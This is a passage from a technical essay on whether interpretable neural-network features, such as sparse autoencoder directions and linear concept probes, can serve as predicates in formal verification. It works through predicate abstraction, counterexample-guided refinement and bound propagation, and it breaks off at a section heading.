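# Interpretable features as abstraction predicates for neural network verification

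## Background: predicates, abstraction and refinement

Formal verification proves mathematically that a system meets a stated requirement. Unlike a test, a proof must cover every possible input, and most programs have far too many to check one at a time. Verifiers, the tools that carry out these proofs, therefore work on an abstraction, a simpler description of the system that groups many concrete states together. In predicate abstraction, this description records only whether each of a few conditions, called predicates, is true of the state. When a proof fails because the description is too crude, the verifier refines it by adding a predicate and tries again.

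Engineers would like to prove things about neural networks, such as those that steer aircraft away from each other, as they do about other programs. But a network's intermediate results are long vectors of numbers, with no names and no obvious questions to ask about them. Interpretability researchers, who study what networks compute internally, have developed methods such as sparse autoencoders and concept probes to find directions in these vectors. They interpret each direction as one unit of information, called a feature. In a related method, causal abstraction, researchers claim that a network matches a simpler algorithm and test the claim by intervening on both. Whether features could do for networks what predicates do for programs depends on what a predicate does in a proof, which a four-line program is enough to show.

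### A lock and an integer

Microsoft's SLAM verifier checks that Windows device drivers follow the rules of the operating system. One rule is that a driver must acquire and release a lock in strict alternation. The retrospective *A Decade of Software Model Checking with SLAM* works through a case that condenses to the following fragment, in which a false condition inside an `assert` counts as an error:

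```
1  locked = false;
2  if (x > 0) { assert(!locked); locked = true;  }   /* acquire */
3  count = count + 1;
4  if (x > 0) { assert(locked);  locked = false; }   /* release */
```

The fragment is correct because x does not change between lines 2 and 4, so the program takes both branches or neither. If x and count are 32-bit integers, a verifier that tried every state would still have to check 2⁶⁵ combinations of x, count and locked at each line.

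The verifier begins with the single predicate *locked*, which it takes from the rule, and tracks nothing else about the program's state. Line 3 therefore becomes an empty step. No predicate mentions x, so the verifier has to allow for both outcomes at each `if`. With only two abstract states per line, the search is trivial, and it finds an error path that skips the acquire on line 2 and then runs the release on line 4 without holding the lock.

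Next the verifier replays this path on the real program. The path requires x > 0 to be false at line 2 and true at line 4, and no value of x satisfies both. The violation is therefore a spurious counterexample, meaning that it exists only in the abstraction. The contradiction depends on x > 0, which the abstraction does not track, so the verifier adds it as a second predicate, rebuilds the abstraction and searches again.

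| Point in the program | Abstract states with *locked* only | Abstract states with *locked* and *x > 0* |
|---|---|---|
| Before line 2 | unlocked | unlocked, x > 0; unlocked, x ≤ 0 |
| Before line 4 | locked; unlocked | locked, x > 0; unlocked, x ≤ 0 |
| Inside the branch of line 4 | locked; unlocked (error) | locked, x > 0 |

The second search finds no error, so the proof is complete. It works because the last column contains no state before line 4 in which the program is unlocked and x > 0. The proof uses only this connection between the new predicate and the old one, so one bit can replace the 32-bit integer x.

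### Soundness, over-approximation and refinement

Every run of the real program is also a run of the abstract one, so if no abstract run reaches an error, no real run does. An abstraction that covers every behaviour of the real system is called sound. It is usually also an over-approximation, meaning that it allows some behaviours the system does not have. These extra behaviours cause false alarms, known as spurious counterexamples. Refinement makes an abstraction more precise, usually after a spurious counterexample is found.

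The handbook chapter by Jhala, Podelski and Rybalchenko, *Predicate Abstraction for Program Verification*, puts this in a compact form. Let φ be a set of states and Preds a finite list of predicates. The abstraction of φ is the conjunction of all the listed predicates that hold throughout φ:

α(φ) = ⋀ { p ∈ Preds : p is true of every state in φ }

Since α(φ) keeps only conditions that φ already satisfies, it contains φ, so the abstraction is sound. At each step of the program, the verifier computes the exact successors of a set of states and applies α to the result. It repeats this until no new states appear. With n predicates there are at most 2ⁿ different conjunctions, so the process must terminate.

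Without abstraction, the search might never end. The chapter's example program assumes y ≥ z, increases x by one while x < y, then asserts x ≥ z. An exact calculation that enters the loop with x ≤ z yields x − 1 ≤ z after one pass, x − 2 ≤ z after two, and so on without end. With the predicates y ≥ z and x ≥ y, the search stops after four abstract states, because x ≥ y and y ≥ z together give x ≥ z at the loop's exit. If x ≥ y is missing, the search reports an error on the path that skips the loop. Replaying that path shows that it is impossible, and refinement proposes x ≥ z as the new predicate, which differs from the missing one but works just as well. A proof therefore rarely depends on one particular predicate. Jhala and colleagues warn that the most detailed predicates, which describe the states along the failed path exactly, may keep the refinement loop running forever.

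A false alarm can also arise when the predicates are sufficient but the abstraction is calculated too imprecisely, which will matter for networks. In Sharygina, Tonetta and Tsitovich (2009), *The Synergy of Precise and Fast Abstractions for Program Verification*, a short program sets y to x + 1 and then tests x < 0 and x < y. These two predicates suffice for the proof, but a common shortcut updates each one separately and loses the fact that x < y must hold whenever x < 0 does. The right remedy for the resulting false alarm is a more precise calculation with the same predicates rather than a new predicate. More precise calculation takes more time. On a slightly larger program, the precise method needed only 2 rounds of refinement but took 3.6 seconds, nearly all of it spent building the abstraction, while one of the cruder methods needed 12 rounds and took 1.5 seconds. A mixture of the two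 finished in under half a second.

Predicate abstraction dates from 1997, when Graf and Saidi's *Construction of Abstract State Graphs with PVS* described a way to build the abstract states automatically with a theorem prover. For each program step and each predicate, the prover tries to show that the predicate holds after the step, and then that its negation does. If both attempts fail, the method treats the predicate's value as unknown, so a weak prover makes the abstraction less precise but not unsound. The user still had to choose the predicates, but the method then verified a data-transmission protocol from Philips without further intervention. Earlier proofs of the protocol had needed people to supply powerful auxiliary facts.

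In 2000 Clarke, Grumberg and colleagues automated the rest of the cycle for hardware designs in *Counterexample-Guided Abstraction Refinement*. They illustrate the method with a traffic light that can be red, green or yellow. An abstraction that merges green and yellow into a single state, "go", permits the endless sequence red, go, go, go, which violates the requirement that the light always turns red again. The real light cannot do this, and splitting the merged state removes the false counterexample. Finding the coarsest split that removes a given counterexample is NP-hard, so their tool uses a fast heuristic. On a Fujitsu design of about 10,000 lines, which two earlier tools could not handle, the method found a subtle error after three refinements.

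The refinement loop is not guaranteed to stop in general, because a program may have infinitely many states and each new predicate rules out only some of the false alarms. In practice, however, SLAM reached a definite answer in over 96% of its runs on large classes of device drivers. According to the retrospective, this is because the rules for drivers mostly concern the order of calls, so a few predicates about the data are enough.

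### The verification question for networks

A feedforward neural network has no loops. Each layer takes the vector from the layer below, multiplies it by a matrix of weights, adds a vector of constants (the biases) and applies a non-linear function to every entry. The standard choice in verification is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(t) = max(0, t), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. The activation at a layer is the vector the network computes there for a given input, and each entry is the value of one neuron.

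A cut after any layer divides the network f into a lower part h, which turns an input x into an activation, and an upper part g, which turns the activation into an output:

f(x) = g(h(x))

If P is the set of permitted inputs, the reachable set h(P) is the set of all activations that these inputs produce at the cut. The activation corresponds to the program's state in the lock example, and a predicate is now a condition on the activation or on the input.

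Verifying a network f means checking whether any x in the set P of permitted inputs gives an output f(x) in a set Q of forbidden outputs. Such an x is a counterexample, and the property holds if there is none. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (Albarghouthi, 2021) points out that nobody can write down a full specification of "recognises cats", so the properties in use are partial. The most studied is robustness, which requires that a small change to the input not change the answer. Another, from aircraft collision avoidance, is that the network should turn the aircraft right if an intruder approaches from the left.

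For ReLU networks the question is NP-complete when linear inequalities describe P and Q. This means that every "yes" answer has a short certificate that a computer can check quickly, and the problem is at least as hard as any other with this property. *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2022) repaired gaps in an earlier proof and showed that the problem is already NP-hard for networks with a single hidden layer and a single output. The paper's certificate lists whether each ReLU is on (passing its input through) or off (giving zero). Once these choices are fixed, the network is a linear function, and what remains is a linear program, solvable in polynomial time. The difficulty is therefore in finding the on-or-off choices, each of which is a true-or-false condition.

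Interval bound propagation takes the least computation of any method that gives a sound answer without making these choices. It stores a lower and an upper bound for every neuron and pushes the bounds through the network layer by layer. For a weighted sum, the verifier adds up the smallest possible contributions to get the new lower bound and the largest to get the upper one. For example, if x lies between 5 and 10 and y between 20 and 30, then 3x + 2y lies between 55 and 90. For a function that never decreases, such as ReLU, the verifier only needs to apply the function to both bounds.

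The weakness of the method shows up in a network with two hidden neurons, which Elboher, Gottschlich and Katz (2019), in *An Abstraction-Based Framework for Neural Network Verification*, use to illustrate how a network computes. From a single input x it forms

a₁ = ReLU(x), a₂ = ReLU(−x), output = a₁ + 2a₂

Suppose that the permitted inputs run from −1 to 1 and that outputs above 2.5 are forbidden. Interval bound propagation puts a₁ and a₂ each between 0 and 1, and therefore the output between 0 and 3, so the proof fails even though the true maximum is 2, at x = −1. The bound of 3 comes from the activation (1, 1), which is inside the box of bounds but unreachable, because no input makes both neurons positive at once. This is a spurious counterexample, like the release without a lock, and the predicate x ≥ 0 removes it in the same way. If x ≥ 0, then a₂ is zero and the output is at most 1;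 if x < 0, then a₁ is zero and the output is at most 2, so the output stays below 2.5 in both cases.

Albarghouthi attributes such losses to intervals being non-relational, meaning that they bound each neuron separately and don't capture how neurons depend on one another. His most extreme example adds x to −x. The output is always zero, but for x between 0 and 1 the interval method returns the whole range from −1 to 1. Richer shapes than boxes, such as zonotopes (which let several neurons share the same underlying variables), preserve some of these relations but require more computation.

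### Where candidate predicates come from

The sign of x is the obvious predicate for the two-neuron network. The right predicates for a large program are harder to guess, but the program text helps. Graf and Saidi consider it essential to include the guards, the conditions under which each step of the program may happen. Clarke and colleagues automatically extract conditions from the program and the specification and build the first abstraction from them. SLAM starts from the guards in the rule and finds further predicates in the proof that a path is impossible. All three rely on work someone has already done. A programmer wrote `if (x > 0)` because the two cases needed different treatment, and that distinction has a good chance of being useful in the proof.

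A ReLU network has branch conditions of a sort, since each ReLU is either on or off, and many verifiers split on these conditions. But they are poor substitutes for a program's guards. There is one for every neuron, so a large network can have millions, and nothing in the weights identifies the few that are relevant to a given property. They are also a by-product of adjusting the weights until the outputs fit the data, so no one chose them.

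Many individual neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated concepts. For example, one neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1 responds to both the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. The condition "this neuron is above 1" is still a legitimate predicate because it is true or false of every activation, and a proof that uses it correctly is sound even if the predicate means nothing to people. But a predicate that groups cats with cars is unlikely to help with a property that concerns only cars. Any benefit from interpretable features would come from helping to choose predicates. Programs have guards for this step, and networks have no equivalent.

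Existing methods that apply abstraction and refinement to neural networks don't rely on what the neurons represent. Elboher and colleagues shrink the network by merging neurons. They first rewrite it, using at most four times as many neurons, so that each hidden neuron's outgoing weights all have the same sign and raising the neuron's value moves the output in one known direction. They then merge only neurons in the same layer that share both the sign and the direction, and set the new weights so that the smaller network's output is never below the original's. If the smaller network's output stays under a limit, the original's does too. After a spurious counterexample, the method splits some of the merged neurons again. This made an existing verifier, Marabou, considerably faster in most cases on networks for airborne collision avoidance.

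A later method merges neurons with similar interval bounds and accounts for the resulting error by widening the next layer's biases into intervals. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (Elboher, Isac and colleagues, 2025) uses this method in a scheme that would let an independent program check both the proof for the small network and the claim that this network over-approximates the large one. Both methods use arithmetical criteria, so they can merge two neurons because their weights have the same sign or their ranges happen to coincide, regardless of what each neuron detects.

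### Sparse autoencoders and linear concept probes

A common explanation for polysemantic neurons is that a layer represents more features than it has neurons, so the features have to overlap. On this view, the natural units are directions in activation space, each spread over many neurons. Researchers look for these directions with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a model that learns to rewrite an activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. They run the network on a large body of data, record the activations at one layer, and train the SAE on these records without labels, keeping the network fixed.

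Let a be an activation with d entries and let m, usually much larger than d, be the size of the dictionary. The encoder turns a into m coefficients:

z = σ(E a + c)

Here E is a matrix and c a vector, both learned, and σ is the encoder's activation function. With σ = ReLU every coefficient is zero or positive. Two popular alternatives are JumpReLU, which sets a coefficient to zero unless it exceeds a learned threshold, and TopK, which keeps the k largest coefficients and sets all others to zero. The decoder then adds up the dictionary directions D₁, …, Dₘ in the proportions that the coefficients give, together with a constant vector b:

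â = b + z₁D₁ + z₂D₂ + … + zₘDₘ

Training looks for the E, c, D and b that minimise the average, over the recorded activations, of

‖a − â‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + zₘ)

The first term penalises a poor copy, and the second penalises large coefficients, which drives most of them to zero. The number λ sets the balance between the two terms. The directions are usually fixed at length one, because otherwise training could shrink the coefficients and lengthen the directions to match, which would lower the penalty without setting more coefficients to zero. TopK limits the number of non-zero coefficients directly, so it can omit the second term.

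A toy example has d = 2, m = 3, b = 0 and the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The encoder might map the activation a = (3.6, 0.9) to z = (3, 0, 1). The decoder then returns â = (3.6, 0.8), using two of the three directions. The reconstruction error is a − â = (0, 0.1). This error is generally not zero, so a proof about g(â) is not yet a proof about g(a).

Each direction Dᵢ, with its coefficient zᵢ, is a candidate feature. A person or a language model then names the feature by looking at the inputs on which zᵢ is largest and describing what they have in common.

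A concept probe works the other way round and starts from the name. Someone picks a concept, say "there is a pedestrian in the picture", and labels a set of inputs with y = 1 if the concept is present and y = 0 if it is absent. A linear concept probe is a classifier that computes a weighted sum of the entries of the activation and turns it into a probability:

p(a) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·a + β)))

Training fits the direction w and the number β by minimising the average of −y log p(a) − (1 − y) log(1 − p(a)), which is small when the probe gives high probability to the correct labels. The probe classifies the concept as present when p(a) > 1/2, which is equivalent to w·a + β > 0. The boundary is flat and divides activation space in two. Verifiers for ReLU networks already accept linear inequalities like this one as constraints.

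A probe's accuracy measures how well a weighted sum of the activation's components predicts the concept on the labelled examples. It does not establish how the probe behaves on the rest of the reachable set, or whether the upper part g uses the direction w.

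## Turning a learned feature into a true-or-false condition

Sparse autoencoders and concept probes return numbers, but a verifier needs a yes or a no. The usual conversion is a threshold, zero for a coefficient and one half for a probability. Any threshold yields a legitimate predicate. To be useful in a proof, and to mean what its name suggests, the predicate has to meet five requirements:

1. The condition has a value on every activation, including those from inputs unlike anything in the training data. A feature that people have described only through its strongest examples is therefore not yet a predicate.
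2. It matches the human concept in its name. Otherwise readers can mistake a correct proof about the feature for a proof about the concept.
3. The network's computation depends on it. A probe can pick up information that the rest of the network ignores.
4. A verifier can compute sound bounds with it. The solver has to accept the condition as a constraint, and the limits it derives have to hold for every activation that satisfies the constraint.
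5. It removes spurious counterexamples at an acceptable cost. Splitting a problem in two doubles the work unless the halves are easier, and repeated splitting produces a search tree of exponentially increasing size, as *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* (2026) notes.

A condition can meet some of these requirements and fail others, which a simplified version of the earlier two-neuron network makes easy to see. Its input x lies between −1 and 1, and it computes

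a₁ = ReLU(x), a₂ = ReLU(−x), y = a₁ + a₂

The output y is the absolute value of x, which never exceeds 1 here. Interval bounds put a₁ and a₂ each between 0 and 1, which gives only y ≤ 2. The candidate feature is the direction (1, −1), with the condition a₁ − a₂ > 0. Since a₁ − a₂ = ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) = x, the condition holds exactly when x is positive.

### Half-spaces

A linear probe's condition, w·a + β > 0, holds on a half-space, everything on one side of a flat boundary. A ReLU sparse autoencoder produces the same shape. If eᵢ is row i of the encoder matrix E, feature i has the score

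sᵢ = eᵢ·a + cᵢ

and its coefficient zᵢ is positive exactly when the score is. Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Projecting Assumptions*, show that JumpReLU features are half-spaces too. The learned threshold takes the place of zero and moves the boundary without tilting it.

The boundary is perpendicular to the encoder row eᵢ. By a feature's direction, people usually mean the decoder direction Dᵢ, which training does not force to match eᵢ. A proof that splits on Dᵢ·a > 0 is sound, but it uses a different predicate from the one whose examples someone inspected to name the feature.

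### TopK features and their competitors

In a TopK autoencoder, a feature is on if its score is positive and at most k − 1 other features outrank it. Its value therefore depends on the whole dictionary. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, give a one-dimensional example with three features and k = 2. If the activation is a single number t, the scores are

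s₁ = 1, s₂ = t + 2, s₃ = 2 − t

The score of feature 1 stays at 1, while s₂ exceeds 1 when t > −1 and s₃ exceeds 1 when t < 1. Feature 1 is therefore off between −1 and 1, where both competitors outrank it, and on below −1 and above 1, where only one does. The region where it is on has two separate pieces, so it is not convex, meaning that a line segment between two of its points can leave it. As a result, neither one linear inequality nor several that must all hold at once can describe the region.

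In general, each choice of k features defines one convex cell, in which every selected feature scores at least as high as every rejected one. This takes k(m − k) linear inequalities for a dictionary of m features. A feature's region is the union of the cells where it is selected, restricted to points where its score is positive. *SplInterp* (Budd, Ideami and colleagues, 2025) shows that the cells form a power diagram, which assigns each point to the nearest of a set of centres after adjusting the squared distances by weights. For m = 12,288 and k = 128, as in some experiments on the language model GPT-2, each cell takes about 1.56 million inequalities and the number of possible choices exceeds 10³⁰⁰. The permitted inputs of a particular problem may reach only a few cells, but the verifier has to prove which ones.

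A proof has to handle ties, which occur on the borders between cells, because a permitted input may land exactly on a border. Budd and colleagues leave the borders out of their description because they have no volume, and this omission matters little for statistics. Zhang and colleagues break ties with a fixed ordering of the features, which gives the condition a value everywhere. A verifier can also include the border in both cases, because the cases only have to cover all activations and may overlap.

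The dependence on competitors matters in practice, not only in constructed examples. *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compares the features that are on for a text with those that are on for a paraphrase. In a GPT-2 autoencoder of the size just mentioned, the gap between the last selected score and the first rejected one was below 0.01 for 54% of the examples. Paraphrasing switched off the features closest to the cutoff in 94.1% of cases and those farthest from it in 0.6%. A feature may therefore switch off while its own score barely changes. A predicate that flips within a small set of permitted inputs cannot summarise that set with one truth value and is harder to read as a stable concept, though this does not threaten soundness.

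The TopK condition is simpler when the kth-largest score is negative, which Huang and colleagues observe is often the case for large k. Every feature with a positive score is then among the selected ones, so the condition reduces to the half-space sᵢ > 0. If a verifier can prove that the kth-largest score is negative for all permitted inputs, it can ignore the other features' scores.

### What the conditions cost in a solver

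Many verifiers search by branch-and-bound. As *Closing the Loop* (2026) defines it, the verifier keeps a list of subproblems and computes bounds on the network's output for one of them. If the bounds settle the question, the verifier removes that subproblem; otherwise, it splits the subproblem and adds the parts to the list. It can split an input's range, or split on a neuron by fixing whether a ReLU is on or off. A half-space feature offers another kind of split, on a weighted sum of several neurons. One branch adds the constraint w·a + β ≥ 0, and the other adds w·a + β ≤ 0.

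Receiving a constraint is not the same as benefiting from it. A simple bounding pass treats each neuron independently and therefore can't use an inequality that restricts a neuron deep inside the network. *Beta-CROWN* (2021) solves this for single-neuron splits with multipliers. Suppose that s(a) ≥ 0 holds throughout a branch. Then for any number μ ≥ 0,

y ≤ y + μ·s(a)

so any upper limit on the right-hand side is also an upper limit on y. The verifier searches for the μ that gives the lowest limit, and a bad choice makes the bound looser without making it wrong.

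*General Cutting Planes for Bound-Propagation-Based Neural Network Verification* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) extends bound propagation to any linear constraint on neurons in any layers, which includes a feature's half-space. The resulting verifier was the first to solve every instance of the standard oval20 benchmark, and on the harder oval21 it verified twice as many instances as the best tool in the 2021 verification competition. These gains came from cutting planes, which differ from feature conditions because they are inequalities that hold for every run of the network and only tighten an approximation. A feature condition holds in one branch and fails in the other, so the verifier must check both branches for the proof to be sound.

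Some verifiers instead pass the whole problem to a mixed-integer solver, which handles linear inequalities over ordinary numbers and binary variables (those restricted to 0 and 1). *A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2017) sets out the standard encoding of a ReLU, with one binary variable and four inequalities. Only unstable ReLUs need the variable, that is, those whose input can take either sign. The same device works for a half-space feature. If w·a + β lies between L and U for all permitted inputs, with L negative and U positive, the constraints are

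L(1 − δ) ≤ w·a + β ≤ Uδ

With δ = 1 they leave the range from 0 to U, and with δ = 0 the range from L to 0.

A TopK feature is on if its score is positive and at most k − 1 other features rank higher. To count those features, the solver needs a binary variable for each other feature, equal to 1 if that feature ranks higher. It needs no variable for a feature that ranks higher for all permitted inputs or lower for all of them. For solvers that work only with true-or-false variables, *Encoding Cardinality Constraints using Generalized Selection Networks* (2017) builds such counts from small sorting circuits that put the k largest entries in order.

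| What the solver encodes | Shape | Cost in a mixed-integer encoding |
|---|---|---|
| One probe, ReLU or JumpReLU feature | Half-space | 1 binary variable |
| One TopK feature | Union of convex pieces, possibly separate | Up to m − 1 binary variables and a count |
| The full reconstruction â | A different linear formula in each cell | About m binary variables, less those that bounds can settle |

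A half-space feature is thus about as easy to encode as a single neuron, but splitting on it simplifies the problem less. Fixing a ReLU removes one non-linearity, and once *Beta-CROWN* has split every unstable ReLU, the answer is certain. A feature split adds an inequality without directly removing any non-linearity, so it helps only if the inequality tightens the bounds, perhaps enough to make some unstable ReLUs stable. Features could therefore guide or shorten a search over neurons, but they can't replace it in a verifier that has to reach a definite answer.

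### The match with predicate abstraction

Taken together, the on-conditions of a whole dictionary form an abstraction, and Zhang and colleagues describe its structure with two maps. For a set A of activations, let on(A) be the set of all features that are on throughout A. For a set M of features, let region(M) be the set of all activations at which every feature in M is on. Then

A ⊆ region(M) exactly when M ⊆ on(A)

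The proof is short because both sides mean that every feature in M is on at every activation in A. Two maps related in this way form a Galois connection. Both maps reverse inclusion, so enlarging A can only remove features from on(A), and adding features to M can only shrink region(M).

Applying on to A and then region to the result gives region(on(A)), the smallest region containing A that the features can describe in this way. This is the map α from predicate abstraction, with "feature 1 is on", "feature 2 is on" and so on as the predicates, and it is sound for the same reason.

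The parallel is close but incomplete, because Zhang and colleagues record only which features are on. *Model Checking as Program Verification by Abstract Interpretation (Extended Version)* (2025) defines the predicate abstraction domain by adding the negation of each predicate and then forming conjunctions. In the two-neuron network, the condition a₁ − a₂ > 0 holds for all inputs between 0.2 and 1, and the abstraction records it. The condition fails for all inputs between −1 and 0, but an abstraction with only on-conditions records nothing there, so it allows every activation. Adding the predicate "feature i is off" for each i fixes this. For a ReLU feature, the off-condition is also a half-space, so every conjunction is a convex region that a linear solver can handle.

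Conjunctions alone can't describe the full input range from −1 to 1, because the feature is on for some of those inputs and off for others. Program verifiers therefore keep a set of abstract states. In *Heuristics for Selecting Predicates for Partial Predicate Abstraction* (2018), each predicate has its own Boolean variable, and an abstract state represents all the concrete states that match its values for those variables. *Predicate Abstraction with Indexed Predicates* states the Galois connection between sets of concrete states and sets of abstract states. In the two-neuron network, the full range becomes two abstract states, on and off, which the verifier can bound separately.

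A verifier also has to compute on(A) differently from Zhang and colleagues, who collect the features that are on for every training example of a concept in their experiments. A verifier can't rely on examples, because a feature may be on at every sampled activation but off at a reachable, unsampled one. Including that feature in on(A) would make the region too small and the abstraction unsound. The verifier therefore has to prove that a feature's score stays positive throughout A before including it. If it can't, it leaves the feature out, which makes the abstraction less precise but keeps it sound, as with the unknown values in Graf and Saidi's method.

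The theorem's proof uses no property of the network or its training, so the theorem holds equally for half-spaces in random directions and is no evidence for learned features. Zhang and colleagues also point out that combining existing features never creates a boundary that none of them has. If the dictionary lacks a distinction, someone has to change the dictionary or how it is trained. This corresponds to the point in refinement where the current predicates are not enough and the verifier needs a new one.

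### Splitting on the raw activation

The safest way to use a feature is to split the proof into two cases, one for activations where the condition holds and one for activations where it fails. Every activation belongs to one of the two cases, so the proof is sound whatever the feature means. A badly chosen feature can slow verification, but it can't make a false property provable. The same is true when *Beta-CROWN* splits on a single neuron, even a polysemantic one.

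The split doesn't always help. Suppose the verifier applies a₁ − a₂ > 0 to the two-neuron network but considers only the box of values for a₁ and a₂, which is a unit square. The condition keeps the half where a₁ is larger. That half includes points such as (1, 0.99), where y = 1.99, so the bound on y barely improves. Multipliers can't bring the bound below 2, because a₁ + a₂ + μ(a₁ − a₂) equals 2 at the corner (1, 1) for every μ, so its maximum over the square is at least 2.

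The improvement comes from translating the condition into a constraint on the input. Using the identity a₁ − a₂ = x, the verifier can restate the first case as x > 0, where a₂ is zero and y ≤ 1. In the second case, x ≤ 0, so a₁ is zero and again y ≤ 1. Together, the two cases prove the exact bound.

Most verifiers would not find the identity and would use linear approximations instead. For x between −1 and 1, a₁ is at most (x + 1)/2 and a₂ is at least −x. Subtracting gives

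a₁ − a₂ ≤ (3x + 1)/2

which is positive only if x > −1/3. On the smaller range, interval bounds give a₁ ≤ 1 and a₂ ≤ 1/3, so y ≤ 4/3. Repeating the calculation with the new range gives x > −1/7 and y ≤ 8/7, then x > −1/15 and y ≤ 16/15. The bounds approach 1 without reaching it. One pass is enough if the property to prove is y ≤ 1.5, and no number of passes is enough for y ≤ 1.

*Clip-and-Verify* (Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, 2025) automates this backward step. Given one linear constraint on the inputs, a closed formula shrinks the input box as far as the constraint allows, in time proportional to the number of inputs. The verifier then updates the bounds inside the network from stored linear formulas. For one network with several thousand neurons, this took 0.3 seconds per subproblem, compared with up to 10 seconds for recomputing the bounds from scratch. On some benchmarks, the method cut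 the number of subproblems by up to 96%. It takes its constraints from splits on neurons and from the property under test, but it can accept linear constraints from other sources, so it could use a feature's half-space once the verifier has translated it into an inequality on the inputs.

With more than one input, a box may be too crude to represent the result. *Learning to Split* (2025) describes a toy network in which one ReLU split closes a branch immediately, while another yields only x₁ ≤ x₂ in one branch and x₁ ≥ x₂ in the other. If both inputs range from −1 to 1, the smallest box around the points with x₁ ≤ x₂ is the original box, so the box can't be shrunk. Zhou and colleagues have a second procedure for such cases that keeps the inequality as a constraint during optimisation. With x₁ ≤ x₂ as a constraint, the largest value of x₁ − x₂ falls from 2 to 0. Feature conditions usually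 involve many inputs, so they would often need this second procedure, which takes more computation.

The two-neuron example exaggerates how much the feature contributes. Splitting on either ReLU would work as well, and a verifier that uses linear upper bounds needs no split, because a₁ ≤ (x + 1)/2 and a₂ ≤ (1 − x)/2 together give a₁ + a₂ ≤ 1. The feature's value depends on the bounding method and the splits already available.

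The example also shows that splitting on a feature can help a proof even if the feature fails the requirement that the network's computation depend on it. Moving the activation along the direction (1, −1) raises a₁ and lowers a₂ by the same amount, which leaves y unchanged. A researcher who intervened on this direction and watched the output would correctly conclude that the upper part of the network does not depend on it. Yet splitting on it completes the proof, because in the lower part of the network the sign of a₁ − a₂ determines which neuron is zero. Dependence is still a reasonable guide when searching for predicates, and any claim about what the network uses must establish it.

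### Replacing the activation by its reconstruction

Replacing the activation a with the autoencoder's reconstruction â would let the verifier reason about a few active features, but it would also change the network being verified. Suppose the autoencoder returns â = 0.9a. The output computed from the reconstruction is then 0.9(a₁ + a₂), which is at most 0.9. A verifier that works only with â would therefore certify that y ≤ 0.95, even though the real network outputs 1 at x = 1.

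Training with a penalty on large coefficients normally causes this kind of shrinkage. Suppose a single direction of length one has to reconstruct a positive amount a, using a coefficient z. Minimising (a − z)² + λz gives z = a − λ/2 as long as a exceeds λ/2, so even the best coefficient is too small by λ/2.

To make the proof sound, the verifier has to add the reconstruction error back. Here the error is 0.1a, and it contributes 0.1(a₁ + a₂) to the output. If the verifier treats the error as a function of the same activation, this contribution is at most 0.1 and the bound is 0.9 + 0.1 = 1.0, which is exact. If it computes a separate interval for each neuron's error over the whole input range, each error lies between 0 and 0.1 and the bound becomes 0.9 + 0.2 = 1.1. This bound is sound but looser, because separate intervals don't capture that the two errors are never both positive.

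In the method of Elboher and colleagues, a conclusion about the merged network carries over to the original only if the merged network over-approximates it. Sparse autoencoder training imposes no such condition. It lowers only the average error, while a proof needs a limit on the error across the entire reachable set. With TopK and JumpReLU autoencoders, two almost identical activations can also have clearly different reconstructions because, as Budd and colleagues note, the reconstruction is discontinuous at the borders between cells. For ReLU autoencoders it is continuous.

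A TopK autoencoder that reconstructs activations more accurately may also be a worse source of predicates. When Huang and colleagues raised k from 32 to 128, the mean squared error of their widest autoencoders fell from 1.35 to 0.89, but the chance that a rare feature stayed on under paraphrase, averaged across three dictionary sizes, fell from 64.5% to 49.7%.

### Reading the condition as a human concept

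Suppose someone sets the threshold in the two-neuron network at 0.1 and labels the condition a₁ − a₂ > 0.1 "x is positive". The condition is equivalent to x > 0.1, so it misses positive inputs up to 0.1, which make up a tenth of the positive range.

The mislabelled feature still works for splitting the analysis into two cases. When it is on, y ≤ 1 as before. When it is off, x ≤ 0.1, so interval bounds give a₁ ≤ 0.1 and a₂ ≤ 1, and hence y ≤ 1.1. The resulting bound is correct, though a little looser than with a threshold of zero.

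The label misleads readers when it is used to state the result. A verifier can correctly prove that y > 0.1 whenever the feature is on. Someone who relies on the label will think this means y > 0.1 whenever x is positive, which is false at x = 0.05. Rechecking the proof won't reveal the mistake, because the proof contains the inequality, not the label.

In this case the label is easy to compare with the condition, because "x is positive" is itself a formula. No one has a formula for "there is a pedestrian in the picture", so the evidence for that label has to come from outside the proof. Zhang and colleagues treat a concept as the set of its examples. The mismatch can then be measured as the share of examples the feature misses plus the share of other inputs it wrongly includes. They also prove which of these sets can be separated by combinations of ReLU features. But the measurement covers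 only the data used to make it. The proof also covers permitted inputs that nobody has labelled, and a pedestrian feature may be wrong on those even if it is right on every labelled photograph.

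## Concept probes already used in network verification

Since 2020, several groups have used learned concepts in formal proofs about image networks. Most use the concept to state the property being verified, because nobody can write a formula over pixels for "the road bends right". A wrong label therefore affects what the result means as well as how quickly the verifier reaches it.

### A classifier for "the road bends right"

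The earliest of these proofs is in *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks* (2020), by Cheng, Huang and colleagues. They examined a network that Audi had developed as a standby system for automated driving, which computes the car's next waypoint and orientation from camera images. A typical property is that the network never suggests steering far to the left when the road bends right. Besides the missing formula, the network's size was an obstacle, because such networks can have millions of neurons.

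Cheng and colleagues address both problems by cutting the network close to its output and training a classifier on the activations at the cut, using images that people have labelled. In the notation f(x) = g(h(x)), let κ(a) be 1 if the classifier detects a right bend in the activation a, and 0 if it does not. Both κ and the upper part g start from the same activation, so the verifier can ignore the large lower part h. It only has to look for a vector a with κ(a) = 1 for which g(a) lies in the set Q of forbidden outputs. Two lemmas state when the search is enough:

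1. If no vector a at all has κ(a) = 1 and g(a) in Q, the network is safe on every right bend.
2. Let S be a set that contains h(x) for every input x. If no vector a in S has κ(a) = 1 and g(a) in Q, the network is safe on every right bend.

The proof is by contradiction. If some image x of a right bend led to a forbidden output, its activation h(x) would lie in S, κ would be 1 there, and the search would have found it. This argument relies on an assumption that Cheng and colleagues call perfect generalisation. They train the classifier until it makes no mistakes on the labelled images, then assume it makes none on any other input, so κ(h(x)) = 1 exactly when x shows a right bend. The proof needs only part of this assumption, that the classifier detects every right bend. False alarms do not affect soundness, because they only give the verifier more activations to check.

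### A region around the training activations

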